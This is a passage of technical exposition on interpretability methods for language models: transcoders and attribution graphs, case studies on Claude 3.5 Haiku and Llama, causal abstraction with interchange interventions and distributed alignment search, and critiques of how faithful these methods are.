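This convenience does not seem to make the latents harder to read. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on Pythia 410M, without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that skip transcoders, which add a linear path from the layer's input to its output, give a better trade-off between readable latents and accurate predictions.

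Models often strengthen the same information over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer then learns a separate latent each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a path of seven steps made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen. They work at Anthropic, and they avoid such chains with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the latents that read at layer $\ell'$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

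$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the prediction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. In the Copenhagen case, the CLT gathered the whole chain into latents at layer 1.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how latents produce one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues begin with a replacement model, in which the CLT's predictions replace every MLP output while attention works as usual. Small errors in early layers affect everything after them. For an 18-layer research model and a CLT with 10 million latents, the replacement model chose the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To leave out easy cases, the test used only prompts where the original model was right but gave its answer a probability below 80%.

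Agreement on half the prompts is too low for studying a particular answer, so the researchers next build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (the weights with which each head averages earlier positions) and normalisation scaling factors, and fix these values in the replacement model. They also record the difference between each real MLP output and the CLT's prediction, and add it back as a constant. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way, because the constants would correct the output of even a badly trained CLT.

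With attention and normalisation frozen, the connections between latents are linear. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the added constants (called error nodes) and the likely next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A backward pass from the target, which treats every nonlinear part as a constant, gives all its incoming edges. Suppose a latent that promotes the answer "Austin" receives 2.4 from a "Texas" latent, 1.5 from a "say a capital" latent and 0.6 from an error node. Its score before the activation function is 4.5. Halving the activity of "Texas" should lower it to 3.3. The graph offers no explanation of the 0.6, because error nodes have no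 incoming edges.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to sum to one. In the example, "Texas" supplies $2.4/4.5 = 0.53$ of the input to "say Austin". If "Dallas" supplies 0.8 of the input to "Texas", its influence along this path is $0.53 \times 0.8 = 0.43$. With the scaled weights in a matrix $A$, the influence along paths of every length is

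$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. For one prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained, though hundreds are common.

Researchers then label the latents and group those with a similar role into supernodes. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three latents respond to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this answer, so researchers can treat the three as one. They do this grouping by hand because none of the automatic methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried could handle every case.

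All this describes the local replacement model. The researchers test the description by intervening on the original model, usually by setting a supernode's latents to a negative multiple of their normal values and observing the effect on other latents and the output. They hold the attention patterns fixed here too. If the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, because the experiment and the graph use the same encoder and decoder directions. The researchers therefore learn more from whether C and the output also change as predicted.

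### Recalling a capital in two steps

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a CLT with 30 million latents. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it could use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

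The attribution graph contained both routes. In the longer one, latents for Dallas excited latents for Texas, which combined with "say a capital" latents to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents in Haiku itself, the Texas latents weakened, the "say a capital" latents hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" latents instead, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

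For the most direct test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the latents for California. Then, on the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Because the prompt itself was unchanged, this result is hard to explain without an intermediate step that represents the state. However, the interventions were often stronger than anything that occurs naturally. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is necessary because the latents capture only part of each mechanism.

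In the Dallas case, the researchers could have guessed the intermediate step and looked for it with a probe, but their study of rhyme surprised them. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found latents for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line began, although they had expected the model to choose the rhyme only on reaching the last word. They then activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In the original poem, a similar intervention worked only at the line break. They found latents for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or the CLT had missed the plan.

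### What the graphs leave out

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even for those prompts they explained only a small fraction of the mechanism.

Error nodes account for some of the failures. The largest CLT for Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, with 235 latents active per token. For the research model, the figures were 11.5% and 88. In one example graph from the research model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% could be traced. Errors can also be concentrated on the tokens that most need explaining. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, nearly every node on the scrambled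 words was an error node, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

Frozen attention causes a different kind of failure. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word. The Mary and John task would have the same problem. The heads that Wang and colleagues found to direct attention away from "John" work by changing an attention pattern, so a graph that takes the pattern as given would leave out their effect. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later developed a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between latents and to include these in the graphs (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025).

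The labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked labels using two-digit addition, where they could plot each latent's activity on all 10,000 possible sums. To compute 36 + 59, Haiku estimates the size of the answer along one path and works out its last digit along another. One latent on the second path responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The researchers had thought, based on ordinary text examples, that it represented any sum ending in 5. They could correct this mistake because arithmetic has exact answers, but latents about refusals or harmful requests have no such check.

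### Whether a graph explains the model

A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's outputs, so even if it did so perfectly and left no error nodes, it could still compute them by a different method than the layer does. An SAE carries less of this risk because it only describes the activations, not how the model computed them.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of the problem. The original network computes the absolute value of each input separately, and a transcoder trained on random data learns to do the same. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. A faithful transcoder needs three active latents for this input, but one latent that responds to the whole pattern can produce the right output alone. The transcoder learned the single latent because the sparsity penalty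 favours it.

Suppose this latent outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ in each of the first three places. On the repeated input it gives $(1, 1, 1)$, which is correct. If $x_2$ falls to 0.9, the original network gives $(1,\ 0.9,\ 1)$, but the latent alone gives $(0.9,\ 0.9,\ 0.9)$. An attribution graph would therefore connect each output to all three inputs, although in the original network each output depends only on its own input.

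Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also diverge from the model's computation by skipping intermediate steps. Suppose a model derives B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A faithful CLT would use one latent for each step, but a single latent that detects A can produce B in the first layer and C in the second. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model of logical operations whose true circuit is known. The CLTs replaced multi-step circuits with sums of single-step circuits that matched the model's behaviour.

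The same property that removes repetitive chains can thus remove real steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this about their Copenhagen example, where separate transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another and the CLT graph did not. Because this bias favours fewer steps, it is unlikely to have produced the step through Texas for the Dallas prompt, but the direct route from Dallas to Austin is less certain. For real language models, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* offers only preliminary evidence, from a one-week project, that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

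Ameisen and colleagues measured the problem by making the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each layer, and the sizes of the effects became badly wrong. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better, did slightly worse on this test. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first latent. This result is encouraging, but some of the agreement comes from direct effects that the experiment almost guarantees.

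The Anthropic researchers mainly reply that they treat the graphs as sources of hypotheses and rely on interventions in the original model to confirm them. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final output, and say that they chose their labels and supernodes before running the interventions. This answers the objection for claims like the step through Texas, but not for the many other edges in the same graph, which nobody has tested individually. Ameisen and colleagues describe their checks as coarse, because they usually changed several latents at once and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest.

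Olah adds that having to match the model after every layer limits how far a transcoder can diverge from it. Two sorting programs with the same memory contents after each step would probably be the same program. As a possible remedy, Olah proposes also training the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input as the original layer does. In the toy example, this removed the memorised latent but left some others slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and expects that an exact match might be undesirable in models with superposition.

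Other groups, including participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, the research group EleutherAI and the company Goodfire, have since built their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring latents. The first of these tools used a separate transcoder for each layer, so the results it reproduced cannot all come from skipping steps across layers. However, a single-layer transcoder can still memorise inputs, as Olah's did, and replacement models that agree may share the same error.

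## Causal abstraction: matching a network to an algorithm

In causal abstraction, researchers first write a simple algorithm with named variables, then look for places in the network that might hold those variables. This reverses the usual order of circuit tracing. Finally, they test whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

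### Swapping a sum between two inputs

To compare an algorithm with a network, researchers describe both as causal models. A causal model has variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism, usually with a constant. In a network, the variables are the activations, and the weights determine the mechanisms.

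Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that receives three numbers from 0 to 9 and outputs their sum. One candidate algorithm is

$$S = X + Y, \qquad O = S + Z$$

The network might instead add $Y$ and $Z$ first, or add all three at once. All of these algorithms give the right answer to every problem, so we can't tell from the network's accuracy which one it follows.

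An interchange intervention uses two inputs, called the base and the source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the source, records the value of one variable, and then runs it on the base with that variable fixed at the recorded value.

| Run of the algorithm | $X, Y, Z$ | $S$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Source | 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Base, with $S$ from the source | 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 12 |

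The researcher then picks a location in the network that might hold $S$ and copies its activation from the source run into the base run. This is activation patching, but with an exact prediction of the output. If the location plays the role of $S$, the network should output 12, which is not the right answer to either problem. An output of 6 would mean the swap had no effect, and an output of 15 would mean the location carries everything the network needs for its answer.

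A single output of 12 is still weak evidence. In this pair, each number in the source is 3 higher than in the base, so swapping in any two of the source's numbers gives 12. With the source (2, 4, 8), each choice of two numbers gives a different output.

| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| $X$ | 9 | 7 |
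| $Y$ | 9 | 8 |
| $Z$ | 9 | 11 |
| $X + Y$ | 12 | 9 |
| $X + Z$ | 12 | 12 |
| $Y + Z$ | 12 | 13 |
| $X + Y + Z$ | 15 | 14 |

Even with this source, the researcher cannot tell whether a location holds the sum of $X$ and $Y$ or the two numbers separately, because a later layer could add them. To rule out the second case, the researcher has to check whether $X$ alone can be swapped within the location.

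### Alignment maps and accuracy

An alignment map specifies which activations correspond to each variable of the algorithm and how to translate their values. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a small network that compares bits. For the bits $x_1$ and $x_2$, one neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Both neurons are 0 when the bits match, and one is 1 when the bits differ. The variable "the bits match" therefore corresponds to the two neurons together. The map translates equal activations as "yes" and unequal ones as "no", regardless of which bit was larger.

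For a large network, researchers use the algorithm to define this translation instead of writing it by hand. They choose which activations to translate, and the value the algorithm computes on each input determines what those activations represent. For example, whatever activation the network produces on (4, 5, 6) counts as $S = 9$. The hypothesis would fail if the network produced the same activation on an input with a different $S$.

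The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that the map covers. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. In words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same values as making the matching change to the algorithm.

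Real networks rarely meet this standard, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$ from a dataset $D$, a network $\mathcal{N}$ with location $L$, and an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ with variable $S$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{N}_{L\leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{A}_{S\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

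The bracket is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they don't. The addition task's 1,000 inputs give a million pairs of base and source. In 6.7% of them, $S$ is the same in both, so even a location with no effect on the output would score 6.7%. For a yes-or-no variable, such a location could score 50% or more, so an IIA is hard to interpret without a baseline.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) tests the addition example on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. Up to layer 4, they could locate $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. Between those layers, every partial sum matched the model on some input pairs but not others. $X + Y$ did better than the other two partial sums, probably because the model has access to $X$ but not $Z$ when it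 processes $Y$.

The total scored 100% at every layer, even early ones where the model had not yet added anything. Swapping enough activations to replace all three numbers always replaces the answer too, so this score is not evidence of how the model adds.

Since the model seemed to represent different quantities on different inputs, Pîslar and colleagues combined the algorithms. A combined algorithm might compute $X + Y$ first on some inputs and $Y + Z$ first on others, and have no intermediate step on the rest. Leaving more inputs without an intermediate step raises the IIA, but the algorithm then explains less.

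### Distributed alignment search

The examples so far have assumed that a variable has its own activations, but networks often spread a variable over many activations that also carry other information. Suppose that an activation vector with two entries stores $S$ along the direction $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $Z$ along the perpendicular direction $(0.8,\ -0.6)$, and that later layers add the two values. The base (1, 2, 3) gives the vector $(4.2,\ 0.6)$, and the source (4, 5, 6) gives $(10.2,\ 3.6)$.

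| Part swapped in from the source | Resulting vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | $(10.2,\ 0.6)$ | 14.4 |
| Second entry | $(4.2,\ 3.6)$ | 6.6 |
| Component along $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ | $(7.8,\ 5.4)$ | 12 |

Neither entry behaves like $S$, but the direction does. In general, a researcher can swap a subspace with $k$ dimensions. If the columns of the matrix $R$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activation vectors on the base and the source, the new vector is

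$$\tilde{h} = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b)$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds $R$ by gradient descent, starting from random directions. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the swap as rotating both vectors, exchanging the chosen part and rotating back. At each step, DAS performs this swap on pairs of inputs and adjusts $R$ to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's. The network and the algorithm stay fixed.

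*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS and reported perfect alignments in two small experiments, one with a variable for whether two objects were equal and the other with a variable for whether one word entailed another. The entailment subspace consisted of smaller parts that represented the identities of the words, much like a location that holds $X$ and $Y$ side by side, but the equality subspace did not break down in this way. IIA can therefore be perfect even when a network has only gathered the information it needs to compute a relation and has not yet computed it.

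### Price ranges in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter, instruction-following version of the open model LLaMA. They told the model to answer "yes" if an amount lay between two prices and "no" otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time. They used a variant called Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, and tested four algorithms that all solve the task. The baseline in the table is the approximate IIA with a random rotation instead of a learned one.

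| Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

For example, suppose the range is $1.30 to $8.55, the base amount is $9.50 and the source amount is $3.50. The base should give "no" because $9.50 is above the upper limit. Replacing the base's value for "Is it below the upper limit?" with the source's value should change the output to "yes". Alpaca usually behaved as the first two algorithms predict. The boundary variables were clearest at layer 10, shortly after the model had processed the amount, and reappeared later at the final token.

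A search over so many directions might find a subspace that produces the right outputs by accident. Wu and colleagues tested for this by running the search on a LLaMA model with random weights. The best alignment scored 69%, barely above the 66% for always giving the most frequent answer, and its score fell to zero when they changed the prompts. Alpaca's alignments still scored well after such changes. A subspace learned with one price range scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on another. When the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", the highest IIA was 0.83.

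This is good evidence that Alpaca checks the amount against the limits. It does not show how the model compares two prices, because none of the four algorithms breaks that step down further. Wu and colleagues also say that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct structure, but perhaps not the only one.

### Months and ordinary addition

Llama 3.1 8B can usually answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Language models represent the months in a circle, but Llama does not find the answer by moving six places around it.

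They first used DAS to locate three variables at the last token of the prompt: the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either of the first two with an IIA above 95%. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, but they could swap the answer almost perfectly. The same change happened in the same place for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums such as "6+8=", which suggested that the model uses one mechanism for all four.

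But DAS on the months task could not establish what that mechanism computes, because the model would reach the same month whether it added on a circle of 12 or first computed an ordinary sum, such as 14, and then converted it to a month. Feucht and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by swapping activations between tasks. When they copied the relevant subspace from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, not 2. Swaps of this kind produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never produced a month. They also produced different answers for sums of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. In the other direction, copying from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce February.

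The swaps also helped explain the model's mistakes. On many questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the model had computed the right sum, 30, but failed to convert it into a month.

These results change how to interpret the circles that Engels and colleagues found. Feucht and colleagues could detect a circle where the prompt names the month, but at the last token it appeared only around layers 22 to 25, after the addition. In layer 18, the model instead represents the sum through several repeating patterns, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The pattern with period 2 tracks whether the sum is odd or even, and the one with period 10 tracks its last digit. Just 28 of the layer's MLP neurons do most of this computation. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero lowered it only to 86%.

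Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not find out how it turns 14 into February. Their experiment is still a good example of how the units can be used together. They used an algorithm to decide which variables to look for, DAS to find the subspaces, and the subspaces to find the neurons.

### Learned subspaces, SAE latents and single entries

The *MIB* benchmark of Mueller and colleagues directly compares the units that might hold a variable. For each variable, they measured the IIA from swapping a subspace learned by DAS, selected entries of the activation vector, selected SAE latents, or the whole vector. They selected the entries and latents by training a mask on the same algorithm that supervised DAS. The table gives the IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

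| Variable and model | DAS subspace | Single entries | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question (Llama 3.1 8B) | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Position of the right answer (Llama 3.1 8B) | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Continent of a city (Llama 3.1 8B) | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city (Llama 3.1 8B) | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
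| Carried 1 in addition (Llama 3.1 8B) | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Carried 1 in addition (Gemma 2 2B) | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

DAS did best in most cases, which is unsurprising because only it could fit its directions to the variable being tested. The comparison between SAE latents and single entries is fairer, since Mueller and colleagues selected both in the same way. The latents generally did no better than single entries, and often did worse. This agrees with the earlier evidence that SAEs offer little when the researcher already knows which concept to look for, but it does not test their use for discovering unknown concepts.

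The benchmark also applies the method inside a known circuit. In the Mary and John task, the S-inhibition heads carry two signals about the name to avoid, its position and its identity. Mueller and colleagues wrote an algorithm that predicts the logit difference from these signals and measured its squared error after swaps. Assigning whole heads to each signal gave errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity. Using DAS subspaces within the heads reduced the errors to 2.20 and 2.08, so whole heads are a slightly too coarse unit for this algorithm.

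The carried 1 was the hardest variable to find. When a person adds 17 and 25, the units make 12, so 1 carries over to the tens. Swapping in the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The results were no better than chance in Gemma and only slightly encouraging in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a way that no linear subspace captures.

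*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition based on *MIB*, in which one team added nonlinear functions to DAS. For Llama, this raised average IIA from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 75% to about 84% for its continent. It did not help with the carried 1, where the team's only nonlinear submission scored 53%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map might compute a variable that the model itself never computes, so a higher IIA from such a map does not necessarily mean a better explanation.

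### Features and circuits as special cases

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that the theory covers far more than DAS, with activation patching, circuit analysis, SAEs, steering and causal scrubbing (another way to test a hypothesis by swapping activations) as special cases.

Activation patching is the easiest case because it is already an interchange intervention. Measuring the indirect effect of one component tests an algorithm whose three variables form a chain from input to component to output. Ablating components, including everything outside a circuit, tests a different three-variable algorithm, in which two variables influence the third.

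Geiger and colleagues include features by allowing the researcher to translate activations into new coordinates before intervening, provided the translation is reversible. They call the new coordinates modular features if interventions on them don't interfere with one another, so that changing two of them in either order has the same result. Single activations, perpendicular directions and attention heads qualify. SAE latents fit the definition less neatly, because translating activations into latents is reversible only if the researcher also keeps the reconstruction error. Some of this theory came after the tools it describes. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that the first work on swapping subspaces did not define the kind of abstraction that such swaps test.

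A common theory helps by making researchers state what an explanation predicts. A list of heads predicts little beyond the effect of removing the other heads. The two rules for the Mary and John task predict more, and an interchange intervention could distinguish them. The base would be the usual prompt, and the source would be a text that repeats "Mary" but in which Alice gives the drink. If the model uses the repeated name, swapping in "Mary" from the source should make it answer "John". If the model uses the subject, swapping in "Alice" should leave it with no preference between Mary and John.

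But the theory is so general that an algorithm can easily qualify as a causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues also include LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs on similar inputs and ignores everything inside the network. They represent it as an algorithm with only an input and an output. Any such algorithm is a perfect abstraction if its outputs match the network's, although it explains nothing about how the network produces them. The theory also lets researchers choose the inputs, the measure of agreement and the score that is good enough.

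Choosing the alignment maps is a harder problem. Some early philosophers of mind proposed that a physical system implements a computation if its states map onto the computation's states in a suitable way. Critics replied that this condition is too easy to satisfy. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the question of which maps to allow as still open for neural networks.

### Where candidate algorithms come from

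Researchers also have to supply the algorithm, and according to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), they typically have to specify it in full before they can begin, even though the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) then depends only on its outputs. Pîslar and colleagues point out that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always add useless steps.

Sometimes the task suggests a candidate algorithm. Geiger and colleagues (2021) recommend borrowing algorithms from linguistics and cognitive science. They studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". A known algorithm produced the correct labels by comparing matching phrases and combining the results in a tree. A model based on BERT, an early language model from Google, was right on 88% of new examples and partly followed this tree.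 A simpler network was right on 46% and showed no sign of following it.

Few language model behaviors come with such an algorithm. Wu and colleagues came up with four candidates themselves for the price task, and they name this as a limitation of the method. Earlier work on circular features had suggested a candidate to Feucht and colleagues. It turned out to be wrong, and they found a better one after noticing that months and ordinary sums gave similar DAS results. Circuits and attribution graphs can also suggest candidates, which causal abstraction then tests more strictly.

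A low IIA is hard to interpret because the algorithm, the chosen location or the kind of map may be wrong. For example, the carried 1 was a reasonable variable to look for because children learn to add by carrying. But if Llama adds by combining patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, as Feucht and colleagues found, it may not compute a carried 1, and a better search for one would also fail.

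## When a causal abstraction proves too little

Before running an interchange intervention, a researcher has to choose an alignment map, which determines what gets swapped. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, turn this freedom into an objection:

1. A network implements an algorithm if, under some alignment map, interventions on the two give matching results.
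2. The definition allows any reversible map within each layer, however complex.
3. Under mild conditions, a suitable map exists for every network and every algorithm that solves the same task.
4. The existence of a suitable map, and the perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) that comes with it, therefore shows nothing about which algorithm the network follows.

They conclude that causal abstraction is informative only together with an assumption about how networks encode information.

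### Why a suitable map exists

Sutter and colleagues prove the third step under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one. Texts meet this condition.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
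- The network solves the task.

In the addition example, suppose such a map has to locate $S = X + Y$ in some layer. Since every input has its own activation vector, the map can recover the input from the vector, compute $S$, put it in one coordinate and encode the whole input in the others. Swapping $S$ from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) then gives the combination "$S = 9$, input (1, 2, 3)", which no input produces. The map has to translate this combination back into an activation vector, but nothing restricts which vector it uses. If that vector is extremely close to the one for (4, 5, 3), the network will output 12, as the algorithm predicts. This works even if the network never adds $X$ and $Y$, because the map computes the sum.

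The map cannot run out of vectors, because the vectors that lead to each output form a larger infinity than the combinations that swaps can create.

Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. Their proof does not show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so they also trained maps using reversible neural networks of various sizes.

### High scores on networks that cannot do the task

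The simplest task uses four short vectors. A network must decide whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. A small trained network was right more than 99% of the time. IIA for an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the kind of map. In a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of more than 80%.

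They then used the Mary and John task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable was whether the first or the second person named does the giving. The two smallest models never learn the task, yet non-linear maps could align the algorithm with them too. Before any training, the maps reached 100% IIA on models of every size. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The maps can still succeed because IIA is measured only on runs with an intervention, where the map can supply an answer that the network could not have computed.

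However, trained maps did not match the network to every algorithm. For an algorithm that just copies the first of the four vectors, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but with 1.28 million it scored no more than 55% even on its training examples.

Held-out interventions separated trained from untrained models more clearly. In the main language-model experiment, the training and test sentences differed but shared names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The trained model still reached perfect IIA with a non-linear map and fairly high IIA with a linear one. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' alignment with a randomly initialised LLaMA model had failed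 once the prompts changed.

The test has to change something that the map could have memorised, such as the names. New examples of the same kind are not enough, because the 80% on the random network also came from unseen inputs. Even if the map passes, it might have learned a general way to compute the variable from information that the network stores but does not use.

### What linear maps assume

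Restricting maps to rotations, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, blocks the construction in the proof, because a rotation cannot look up an input and calculate a new value. But DAS assumes that the network represents each variable in a linear subspace. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that SAEs rest on a similar assumption, so DAS results depend on linearity just as SAE results do. If a network encodes a variable non-linearly, DAS may miss it even though the network uses it.

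A two-dimensional linear subspace can contain a circle, so the weekday circle is not an example of a representation that no linear subspace captures. Sutter and colleagues cite stronger evidence for such representations from recurrent networks, an older architecture that can store sequences in this way.

The Pythia results give some support to linear maps. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, linear IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, whereas the most complex map scored nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to treat this as evidence for linear representation, but say they cannot justify the inference formally. Linear IIA was also sometimes higher than the network's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

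A less strict remedy is to allow non-linear maps but report how complex they have to be. Maps with one or two layers aligned perfectly with the Pythia model only later in its training, while an eight-layer map did so from the start. The required complexity therefore reflected a change during training that the best score missed. Nobody has found a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, and researchers who train probes have argued over the same question for years without settling it.

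### Directions that use a dormant pathway

A linear map can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a network with three hidden neurons that returns its input unchanged:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first neuron has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the signal. The table shows what happens when a researcher copies different parts of the hidden vector from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1.

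| Part copied | Resulting vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | $(5,\ 0,\ 1)$ | 1 |
| Second neuron | $(1,\ 0,\ 1)$ | 1 |
| First and second neurons | $(5,\ 0,\ 1)$ | 1 |
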